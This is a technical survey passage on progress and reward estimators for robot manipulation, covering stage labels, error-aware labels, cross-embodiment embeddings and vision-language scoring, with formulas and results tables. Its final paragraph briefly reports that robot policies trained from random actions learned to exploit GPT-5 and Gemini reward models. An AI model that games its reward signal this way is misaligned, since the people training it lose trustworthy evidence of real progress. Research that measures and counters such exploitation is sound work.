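In one set of T-shirt recordings, grabbing the shirt took 5 percent of the time on average, moving it to the center 5, flattening it 25, folding it 55 and putting it away 10. The label is therefore always 0.35 when flattening ends, however long the flattening took. Within a stage, the label still rises with elapsed time, so a pause during flattening counts as progress.

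The model receives the first frame of the recording, eight frames from roughly the last eight seconds, and the robot's joint angles. One network predicts the stage, and another estimates the progress within it. The recent frames can help distinguish states that look alike, but only if the difference shows up within those eight seconds.

Chen and colleagues used 700 labeled folding recordings and reserved a tenth of them for testing. They then had each model classify 36 real-robot rollouts as successes, partial successes or failures. SARM classified 35 correctly, while ReWiND, which learns from time labels, classified 27 correctly.

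SARM still relied on ReWiND's rewound clips to recognize failures, because its training excluded recordings with serious mistakes. Without the clips, its error on expert recordings was slightly lower, but it sorted only 30 rollouts correctly.

Chen and colleagues also used SARM to choose what a policy should imitate. They trained π0 on 200 hours of folding demonstrations that included the actions, giving more weight to actions followed by an increase in estimated progress and no weight to those followed by a decrease. The table shows successes in 12 attempts.

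| Training data | Starting from a flattened shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All demonstrations, ReWiND weights | 6 | 3 |
| All demonstrations, SARM weights | 10 | 8 |

Twelve attempts is a small sample, but SARM also had a clear lead halfway through training. Selecting the fastest demonstrations helped with the flattened shirt but not with the crumpled one, so total duration was a poor indicator of which parts of a demonstration were worth copying.

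SARM's advantage was smaller in a later test by Gu and colleagues, who used several estimators to weight recorded actions on six longer tasks. The policies succeeded in 50.1 percent of attempts with SARM, 46.8 percent with TimeRewarder, and 70.8 percent with Gu and colleagues' own model. SARM scored close to chance on their failure-detection measure, with 45.7 in simulation and 56.4 on real robots. Stage labels mark which part of the task the robot has reached, but not what failure looks like within that part.

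### Labels that fall during an error (REMORA)

REMORA, the estimator introduced with ReSTEP in October 2026, uses both stage boundaries and marked errors. Suppose that progress is v when an error begins, that it had been rising by α per frame, and that the error lasts L frames. During the error, the label falls each frame by

β = min(α, v/L).

After the error, it rises by a constant amount per frame,

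α⁺ = [B − (v − βL)] / n,

where B is the progress value at the end of the stage and n is the number of frames left in the stage.

For example, suppose a stage takes progress from 0.20 to 0.50 in 100 frames, with an error from frame 40 to frame 60. Progress was rising by 0.003 per frame, so it falls by 0.003 per frame during the error. It then rises by 0.006 per frame to reach 0.50 at frame 100.

| Frame within the stage | Label ignoring the error | REMORA's label |
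|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The amount by which the progress label drops during an error is a convention. If a bottle slips in half a second, the label drops by at most half a second's worth of progress, even if picking the bottle up again takes ten seconds. The formula prevents labels below zero, but an error early in a stage can still reduce the credit for the previous stage.

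REMORA handles look-alike states with a visual memory and a rule for choosing between possible answers. The memory has eight slots per camera, and with each new frame the network computes how much of the old content to replace. It then outputs a probability distribution over 201 progress values, which can have several peaks. REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate rather than averaging them.

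In the drawer task, image B would have peaks at 0.2 and 0.8. When B first appears, the previous estimate is 0, so REMORA picks 0.2. When B appears again, the previous estimate is 0.6, so it picks 0.8. Averaging would give 0.5 both times. But if the robot withdraws its hand without putting the object away, the estimate still rises from 0.6 to 0.8 unless the images or the memory show the failure.

The table gives the average error on test recordings and the rank correlation with the labels, which drop during mistakes. SARM was trained on the same labels as REMORA.

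| Method | Parcels: error | Parcels: correlation | Bottles: error | Bottles: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| REMORA, median instead of nearest peak | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.060 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 | 0.035 | 0.978 |

The nearest-peak rule made little difference for parcels, where only one of 196 test recordings contained a mistake. It cut the error by 45 percent for bottles, where 25 of 120 recordings contained a mistake. REMORA's error on bottles was only slightly lower than SARM's, and SARM ordered the frames better.

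The parcel task also tests the frame windows that Liu and colleagues suggest, and it shows that how far back a window reaches matters even when the number of frames stays the same. With four frames spanning a tenth of a second, the error was 0.015. Spreading the four frames over three seconds reduced it to 0.011, about the same as with REMORA's memory.

REMORA needs stage and error labels for each task. Its tests cover two tasks on one robot and measure how well its scores agree with the constructed labels, not whether those scores can train a policy.

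### Learning the direction of change (Event2Reward)

When a cup is dropped, it is easy to say that progress fell but hard to say by how much. *Event2Reward*, also from October 2026, uses the easier judgment. It trains on time labels from successful recordings without incidents and adds rules for four kinds of events.

| Event | Required score during the event |
|---|---|
| Stall | Within 0.02 of the score before the stall |
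| Loss, then recovery | At least 0.1 below the lower of the scores before the loss and after the recovery |
| No further progress | No higher than the score when progress stopped |
| Loss without recovery | At least 0.1 below the score before the loss |

The loss for each frame is the square of the amount by which its score breaks the rule. Suppose the score is 0.60 before the robot drops a cup and 0.65 after it picks the cup up again. While the cup is on the table, the score should be at most 0.50. A score of 0.70 is too high by 0.20, so the loss is 0.04. When progress is lost and then regained, the required gap between scores shrinks if the scores are close to zero.

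To isolate the effect of these rules, the researchers continued training the same initial model with different labels, then trained policies on four simulated LIBERO tasks. With time labels alone, the success rate averaged 19.6 percent during policy training. With added comparisons between successful and failed rollouts, much as Robometer uses, the average was 19.4 percent. Adding the event rules instead raised it to 36.7 percent.

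When a model was trained only on the event rules, without time labels, its scores varied by just 0.002 within a rollout, too little to guide a policy. Nearly constant scores satisfy the rules for stalls and for no further progress. Time labels prevent this by requiring scores to rise from 0 to 1 over a successful recording. A model trained on both still satisfied only 54 percent of the relations in 46 test rollouts that ended in an unrecovered loss, compared with 42 percent for a model trained on time labels alone.

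The full Event2Reward model reached an average success rate of 62.5 percent on 40 LIBERO tasks, compared with 48.0 percent for Robometer and 44.4 percent for the success signal alone. On real robot arms, after 30 minutes of training, it reached 60.0 percent on three insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, while Robometer reached 37.8 percent. On three easier tasks, Event2Reward reached 90.0 percent and Robometer reached 81.7 percent. The reward included a success signal in all these tests.

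For Event2Reward, the researchers inspected about 99,000 robot recordings and kept 72,592, each of which a person labeled independently of an AI model. Skipping training on this collection lowered success on ten LIBERO tasks only from 72.2 to 70.1 percent. Both versions later trained on an average of 20 recordings per task, including labeled events, so a few labels from the task itself may help more than a large general collection. For each real-robot task, the researchers used five successful and five flawed recordings, and labeling the flawed ones took about a minute.

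Gu and colleagues' method, ProgressFlip, obtains similar labels from human takeovers. When a person takes control from a failing policy, ProgressFlip labels the part of the stage before the takeover as failure and the part after it as recovery. If Δ is the predicted change in progress between two frames of the failure, the loss is max(0, Δ + m), where m is a small margin. Any prediction at or below −m gives zero loss, because the amount of progress lost varies between failures. A robot that stalls loses less than one that undoes its work.

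When Gu and colleagues replaced this rule with an exact loss equal to the elapsed time, failure detection on a table-clearing task fell from 91.8 to 60.1. The method requires a person to stand by and let the failure begin. In a pouring task, operators stepped in before any liquid spilled, which left few failures to learn from. ProgressFlip did no better on that task than STEAM, which learns from reversed expert pairs.

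### The cost of the labels

Plain expert videos contain no stage boundaries, error marks or takeovers. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, measured how long such labels take to produce. Twelve annotators labeled 100 recordings, and reviewers checked whether their labels followed the instructions.

| Labels | Minutes of work per minute of video | Accepted without changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stage boundaries | 1.1 | 96% |
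| Stage boundaries, plus poor or failed execution | 1.5 | 90% |
| Progress scores entered by hand | 2.6 | 76% |

At 1.5 minutes of work per minute of video, labeling ReSTEP's 15.7 hours would take about 24 hours.

Unlike REMORA's labels, Grana's reset progress in the current stage to zero after a failure and keep the credit for completed stages. If a robot has finished six of the nine stages of assembling a model airplane and is halfway through the seventh, its progress is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it then drops the screw it is inserting, its progress falls to 6/9, or 0.67. This rule assumes that completed stages stay complete, so it would not fit a robot that knocks off a wing it has already attached.

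Cao and colleagues retrained Robometer on these labels to test them separately from their own model. On the airplane task, the retrained model scored a well-executed moment above a poorly executed one from the same stage in 83.8 percent of comparisons, up from 63.9 percent with Robometer's original kind of labels. On a model-car task, the figure rose from 76.0 to 87.0 percent.

The number of labeled recordings also affects accuracy. With 15 recordings per task, SARM's typical error was 0.75 stages on the airplane and 1.12 on the car. With 100, it fell to 0.49 and 0.54. Grana, which had first trained on 200 other tasks, had errors of 0.31 and 0.39 with 15 recordings.

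Detailed labels can help even when every recording shows a successful attempt. Cao and colleagues collected 12 new successful rollouts per task and used Grana to weight their actions. Policies trained with these weights succeeded in 75 percent of attempts on the airplane task and 67 percent on the car task, compared with 50 and 42 percent without weights. Each figure comes from only 12 attempts.

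A large general-purpose model can estimate progress without labeled recordings of the task, although it still needs a list of the stages. When Cao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for overall progress on the car task, its typical error was 1.58 stages. Asking it to identify the unfinished stage first reduced the error to 0.52 stages. Each query took about 42 seconds. Scoring an average 340-second recording once per second would cost about $38 and, if the queries ran one after another, take about four hours, which makes this approach impractical for rewarding a robot during practice.

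## New tasks, new cameras and different bodies

An estimator is most useful if it can score situations its training videos do not show. Otherwise, every new task, camera or robot needs new expert videos. These three changes affect different parts of an estimator, so a method that handles one may fail on another.

| What changes | Learned order of events | Goal image | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
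| Task | Often wrong | Must be replaced | May leave out details that now matter |
| Camera or background | Still right | Shows the finished task from another angle | Puts the same stage in a different place |
| Body | Right for the objects, often wrong for the movements | Shows the wrong hand | May represent the hand more than the objects |

The main problem with a new task is that events may happen in a different order. An estimator trained on videos of opening a drawer has learned that an open drawer comes late, so it would score a robot that closes the drawer as losing progress. The user therefore has to specify the new task, with a goal image or in words. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, a goal image captures physical details that are hard to describe, but it is sensitive to viewpoint, body, object appearance and layout. Words are easier to supply but less precise. For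 example, "close the drawer" does not specify how much progress a robot has made when it touches the handle.

A new camera shifts the embeddings but keeps events in the right order. Suppose an embedding puts the start, middle and end of a task at 0, 5 and 10 on a line, and a new camera adds 20 to each position. The distances to a goal image from the old camera are then 10, 15 and 20, so the reward falls as the robot advances. Using a goal image from the new camera would solve this, as would basing the reward only on the difference between two frames of the same rollout, because the 20 cancels in both cases. Real cameras change images in more complicated ways, and a badly placed one may not show the object.

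A different body changes both how the hand looks and what it does. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, give the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person can scoop up all five at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one by one. The person's video then never shows two pens in the cup and three on the table. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, add that cameras worn by people and cameras mounted on robots record the same contact from different positions, and that images alone do not determine the forces a robot needs. The robot may also be unable to make the expert's movements, which is the problem EF-GAIfO addresses.

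### Lining up videos of different bodies (XIRL)

XIRL trains an image embedding on videos of several bodies doing the same task, so that frames from the same stage get similar embeddings whichever body they show. Nobody has to label the bodies or pair up the frames. The training method, temporal cycle-consistency, matches a frame from one video to a frame in another, then matches that frame back to the first video. With a good embedding, the second match is the original frame.

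Let aₖ be the embeddings of the first video's frames and bₖ those of the second's. Starting from frame t of the first video, training takes three steps:

1. Average the second video's embeddings, with weights proportional to exp(−‖aₜ − bₖ‖²). Call the result b̃.
2. Give each frame k of the first video a return probability proportional to exp(−‖b̃ − aₖ‖²).
3. Compute the expected frame number μ from these probabilities. The loss is (μ − t)².

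Suppose a video of a hand has three frames with embeddings 0, 2 and 4. If the three frames of a gripper video also have embeddings 0, 2 and 4, every trip returns almost exactly to its starting frame. If the network represents only the gripper, it may put all three gripper frames at 4. Every trip then ends near the hand's third frame, and the losses for the hand's frames are 3.93, 0.96 and almost 0. To lower these losses, the network has to separate the gripper's frames by stage.

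The reward is the negative squared distance to a goal embedding g, divided by a constant κ that sets the scale:

r = −‖φ(o) − g‖² / κ.

The goal embedding is the average over the last frames of all the videos, so no single body determines it. Using this average as the goal assumes that every video ends in success. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) examines XIRL when some videos do not end in success.

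Cycle-consistency does not ensure that the distance to the goal keeps falling. If two four-frame videos both have embeddings of 0, −5, 10 and 5, the loss is practically zero, but the distances to the last frame are 5, 10, 5 and 0. In practice, Zakka and colleagues found that the distance correlated well with progress.

Their main test was a two-dimensional simulation in which a body pushes three objects into a zone. The four bodies were three sticks (short, medium and long) and a two-armed gripper. The long stick can sweep up all three objects at once, and its recordings were on average less than half as long as the gripper's. For each body, the researchers trained the embedding on 1,000 videos of each of the other three, then used the resulting reward to train a policy for the body left out.

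XIRL did clearly better on these new bodies than three other methods: single-camera TCN, a classifier of goal frames, and a method that assumes all bodies work at the same speed. Policies also learned at least as fast from XIRL's reward as from the simulator's own, which is the share of objects in the zone. The camera and background stayed the same, so the test isolates the change of body. The test is also simple because the bodies are flat shapes and the policies received exact positions.

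In a second test, XIRL learned a reward from real videos of people and used it to train a simulated robot arm to push a puck. The arm learned faster with this reward than with the simulator's sparse reward or with an earlier method that needs people to pair frames from the human and robot videos. The earlier method's results came from its original paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm.

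Zakka and colleagues scored real videos of nine manipulators, including a bare hand, tweezers and kitchen tongs, moving five pens into one cup and then into another, but they did not train a real robot. A hand that left the pens in the first cup received about half the reward of a successful one. They had trained the embedding on all nine manipulators, so this tests whether it recognizes an unfinished task, not whether it works on a new body.

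### Twenty human videos and one simulated video

Liu and colleagues changed the body, the background and the camera but kept the task the same. They built real-world copies of three Meta-World tasks and filmed people doing each task 20 times from a fixed viewpoint and 20 times from varying viewpoints. They trained TimeRewarder on 20 human videos, on one simulated expert video, or on both, then trained policies in simulation with eight runs per version. Success rates were low with either source alone and much higher with both.

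A plausible explanation is that the human videos show how the task unfolds from many starting positions, while the simulated video shows what the stages look like with a robot arm. Liu and colleagues did not test this. It may also be that 20 extra videos of any kind make the network less likely to memorize the single simulated one. Adding 20 human videos of a different task instead would distinguish between the two explanations.

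The result shows that human videos can make up for a shortage of robot videos, but using human videos alone worked poorly. It is unclear why, because the human videos introduced people's hands, real images and new viewpoints all at once. When 100 simulated videos were available, adding human videos sped up learning only slightly and left final performance about the same.

Differences in training data and use may explain why TimeRewarder failed with only human videos, while PROGRESSOR's estimator learned from kitchen videos and still separated good from bad robot recordings. PROGRESSOR trained on more than a million frames, whereas TimeRewarder had 20 videos. PROGRESSOR also received a goal image that showed the robot, and its estimates only had to weight recorded actions, while TimeRewarder's had to guide a policy through unfamiliar situations.

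### Asking a general model to order frames (GVL)

All of these estimators need videos of the task, or at least a goal image. A vision-language model has learned from a huge number of images and text, so it may recognize progress on a task that the user only names. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) tested this with GVL, which uses Gemini 1.5 Pro without further training.

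GVL takes 30 frames from a video, shuffles them and prompts a model to estimate the percentage of the task completed in each. Without shuffling, the model returns steadily rising numbers for almost any video, successful or not. The first frame stays in place because many videos would look just as plausible in reverse. The model receives all the frames together, and each estimate can draw on the earlier ones. When it scored each frame separately, its value-order correlation (VOC) on recordings from one robot dataset was −0.08, compared with 0.74 for the full method.

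The main test covered 1,000 recordings from the 50 datasets in Open-X. GVL ordered the frames of most recordings well, while LIV, the language version of VIP, did no better than chance when the goal was given in words. GVL's average VOC was 0.74 on the best-known set of expert demonstrations, −0.01 on DROID, a large household dataset, and −0.85 on RoboNet, where robots move around without a task. Ma, Hejna and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor camera angles in DROID and aimless motion in RoboNet. Aimless motion would explain a score near zero better than −0.85, which means the predicted order was nearly the reverse of the true one.

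GVL had more trouble with 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing gears from a board. Its median VOC was 0.12, but giving the model one scored example of the same task raised it to 0.37. Examples of a person doing the task also helped, so the model could use a demonstration by a different body without retraining.

### Reading the probability of one word (TOPReward)

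GVL works much less well with openly available models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that these models can recognize progress but are bad at expressing it as a number. Their method therefore asks for no number. It shows the model the video up to frame t with a statement that the robot completes the named task, and asks whether this is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word "True":

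rₜ = log P("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction).

If the probability rises from 1 to 20 percent during a rollout, the score rises from −4.6 to −1.6. Scoring a whole rollout takes one pass through the model for each point in time.

The table gives average VOC on successful recordings. The first set covers 33 datasets from Open-X, and the second covers 113 tasks on four robot platforms. Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 are open models.

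| Method and model | Open-X | 113 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| TOPReward, Molmo2-8B | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Robometer | 0.84 | 0.86 |

With the same 8B model, TOPReward did far better than GVL and slightly better than Robometer, without being trained as a reward model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL did better, with a VOC of 0.57 compared with 0.43 for TOPReward. Chen, Harrison and colleagues suggest that Gemini's required chat format interferes with TOPReward, since adding such a format also made the open models perform worse.

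TOPReward shows the frames in their true order, so a model that answered "True" more readily for longer clips would get a perfect VOC. To check for this, Chen, Harrison and colleagues scored finished rollouts of 20 tasks under all 20 instructions, then normalized the scores to sum to 1 for each rollout and each instruction. The correct pairs averaged 0.42, compared with 0.15 for Robometer and 0.05 for guessing. The average score was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with the wrong one, equivalent to probabilities of about 19 and 0.6 percent. The final score thus depends on the task, though clip length could still contribute to the rise within a rollout.

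An extended version of the score also detected success. Given a random success and a random failure from 279 recordings, it ranked the success higher 94 percent of the time with the 8B model and 97 percent with the 32B model. The rate was 93 percent for Robometer, which was trained for this purpose, and 73 percent for GVL.

### Training on robot recordings (RoboReward and Large Reward Models)

Other researchers retrain a vision-language model on robot recordings. One such model, RoboReward, uses success labels and progress scores from people, according to Chen, Harrison and colleagues. *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how RoboReward also makes failure examples from successful recordings by changing the instruction or cutting the recording short. RoboReward's developers report that its performance differs clearly between robots and between camera views, so training on many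 robots has not removed either problem.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, use elapsed time as the label, so people don't have to score the recordings. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording. The recordings came from 20 robot datasets, two collections of human video and two simulators. They trained three separate reward models from the same 8B model. One predicts progress in steps of 0.1, another predicts which of two frames is closer to the goal, and the third predicts whether the task is complete.

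On held-out recordings, training improved the scores only modestly:

| Measure | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Progress: average error | 0.378 | 0.302 |
| Progress: within 0.2 of the label | 42.0% | 50.6% |
| Progress: exactly right | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Comparison: Kendall's coefficient | 0.257 | 0.296 |

An average error of 0.302 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, since a model that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of 0.273 if the test frames are spread evenly over the 11 levels, as the training frames are. A Kendall coefficient of 0.296 means that about 65 in 100 comparisons are correct, up from 63. Some of the remaining error may come from the elapsed-time labels.

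### Measuring against one demonstration (Yuheng)

Yuheng avoids the ambiguity of words by adding a single demonstration. The user picks several keyframes from it and gives each a progress value, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. The model receives the instruction, the keyframes with their values and one frame to score. It outputs a probability for each keyframe, and the progress estimate is the probability-weighted average of the keyframes' values. If the keyframes have values of 0, 0.25, 0.70 and 1, and the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the second keyframe and 0.70 to the third, the estimate is 0.565.

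The values the user assigns to the keyframes define the progress scale. In a drawer-closing test, changing the middle keyframe's value from 20 to 60 percent moved the estimate for that frame from 20.3 to 59.9 percent without retraining.

Yuheng gets its training labels from large AI models, which write a list of stages for each task and then score every frame against that list. The 16,321 training recordings include failures, and the scores can stall or fall. During training, the keyframes and the frame to score often come from different recordings, so the model cannot rely on their timing.

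The test set contains 1,101 recordings of 90 new tasks, and 60 percent of the recordings show a failure or only partial success. The frame-pair columns give how often a model correctly judged whether one of two frames from the same recording was further along or the two were within 10 points of each other. The next column gives how often it put the final state in the correct third of the scale. All figures are percentages, except the average error, which is in percentage points.

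| Model | Frame pairs, successes | Frame pairs, other recordings | Final state | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng, 27B | 80.9 | 69.4 | 78.7 | 9.8 |
| Yuheng, 4B | 78.7 | 69.3 | 74.1 | 11.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.5 | 66.7 | 80.9 | 12.0 |
| Robometer, 4B | 80.1 | 63.2 | 54.6 | 22.9 |
| RoboReward, 8B | 72.9 | 59.0 | 57.3 | 18.5 |

GPT-6 Astra received the same keyframes and did about as well as Yuheng, though it had no training for this purpose. Robometer and RoboReward received only the instruction, because they cannot use keyframes. Yuheng had another advantage because the same procedure produced its training labels and the test labels, although people checked and corrected the test labels. A model that assigned a different but reasonable value to a grasp would lose points on this test.

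The keyframes alone do not explain Yuheng's lead. Liu, Wang and colleagues retrained the same networks with keyframes but used elapsed time as the label, which also meant leaving out the failures. The average of the three agreement scores, which includes comparisons between recordings, fell from 73.3 to 62.7 percent for the small model, slightly below Robometer's 63.5. The large model's average fell further, from 75.7 to 58.5 percent. The larger network apparently learned the link between time and progress more thoroughly, which lowered its scores on recordings where progress does not track elapsed time.

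Yuheng's test of new bodies used four keyframes from a video of a human hand putting a cucumber in a crate. With these keyframes as its scale, the model gave a final score of 97.6 percent to a successful rollout by a two-fingered gripper and 90.1 percent to one by a five-fingered robot hand. When the five-fingered hand dropped the cucumber outside the crate, the score rose to 42.3 percent and then fell to 1.1 percent. The test covers only three rollouts of one task, and hands were already in the training data, since almost a third of the recordings came from a collection that includes human demonstrations.

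### Stalled attempts and small changes

The most common weakness is still scoring failed attempts too high. In one of Yuheng's test recordings, a robot lifted a fork and then dropped it outside the box. The correct score fell from 70 percent to 0, but Robometer's score was 71 percent after the drop. In another, a robot moved a cup into place and then displaced it, so the correct final score was 60 percent, but the scores from Robometer and RoboReward stayed between 93 and 100 percent.

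Some recordings in the test set show a successful rollout that stops halfway. Robometer's average agreement on these was 58.0 percent, and the larger Yuheng model's was 74.7 percent. Part of the problem is that models learn from recordings that nearly always end in success, so the end of a clip suggests completion. Even the larger Yuheng model misjudged about three in ten frame pairs from unsuccessful recordings.

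More examples of failure do not help if the image barely shows the small change that decides the outcome. Chen, Harrison and colleagues expect noisy scores for precise alignment and small objects. Ma, Hejna and colleagues describe GVL as robust to the choice of camera overall, but the view from above lacked the detail to show progress in opening a drawer or removing gears. Yuheng scores one image at a time, so it may confuse opening with closing or lose count while stirring. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest adding recent frames, and wrist cameras or touch sensors for tasks where the gripper hides the contact.

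### From better scores to better policies

The GVL and TOPReward papers gave their models only a mild test as rewards. Both used the scores to weight recorded actions, as in VIP's real-robot tests, so the policies never searched for situations that the models score too highly.

Ma, Hejna and colleagues tested GVL's weights on seven real tasks for the two-armed robot, with ten attempts each. The weights improved results over plain imitation on four tasks, made no difference on one and worsened results on two.

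| Tasks | GVL's VOC | Plain imitation | With GVL's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks that GVL ordered well | 0.43 to 0.73 | 49% | 63% |
| Opening a drawer, removing gears | 0.09 and 0.19 | 65% | 43% |

The average across all seven tasks rose only from 54 to 57 percent. Checking VOC on a few demonstrations before training may therefore be useful, although seven tasks are too few to establish a threshold.

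TOPReward's results were more consistent. Chen, Harrison and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for each of six real tasks and used them to retrain π0. Weighting the actions with TOPReward improved performance on all six tasks and raised the average share of subtasks completed from 48 to 68 percent, again with ten attempts per task. An action received the maximum weight of 2 only if the probability of "True" rose about 32-fold. They did not test weights from GVL or Robometer, so the results do not show whether TOPReward's better scores produce better policies than those methods would.

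Practice by trial and error is a harder test. In the Robometer study, RoboReward's scores improved a pretrained policy on a real arm, though less than Robometer's did. Wu and colleagues took policies trained by imitation and let them practice on new tasks in ManiSkill3. All three reward models raised average success, and the progress model helped most, though the simulator's own reward was better still. Weighting demonstrations by progress scores also improved results on all four real tasks they tried, across two robot platforms. These gains came from a model with an average error of 0.302, so a reward can be useful even when its individual scores are far off. To improve, a policy needs better behavior to receive higher scores on average, and a constant error in every score doesn't change which behavior scores higher.

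Starting from imitation makes practice safer because the policy spends most of its time in situations where the scores are reasonable. In the SOLE-R1 study, policies that started from random actions learned to exploit GPT-5 and Gemini. Yuheng's better scores for failures should make such exploitation harder, but Liu, Wang and colleagues present reinforcement learning as a future use and report no trained policy.
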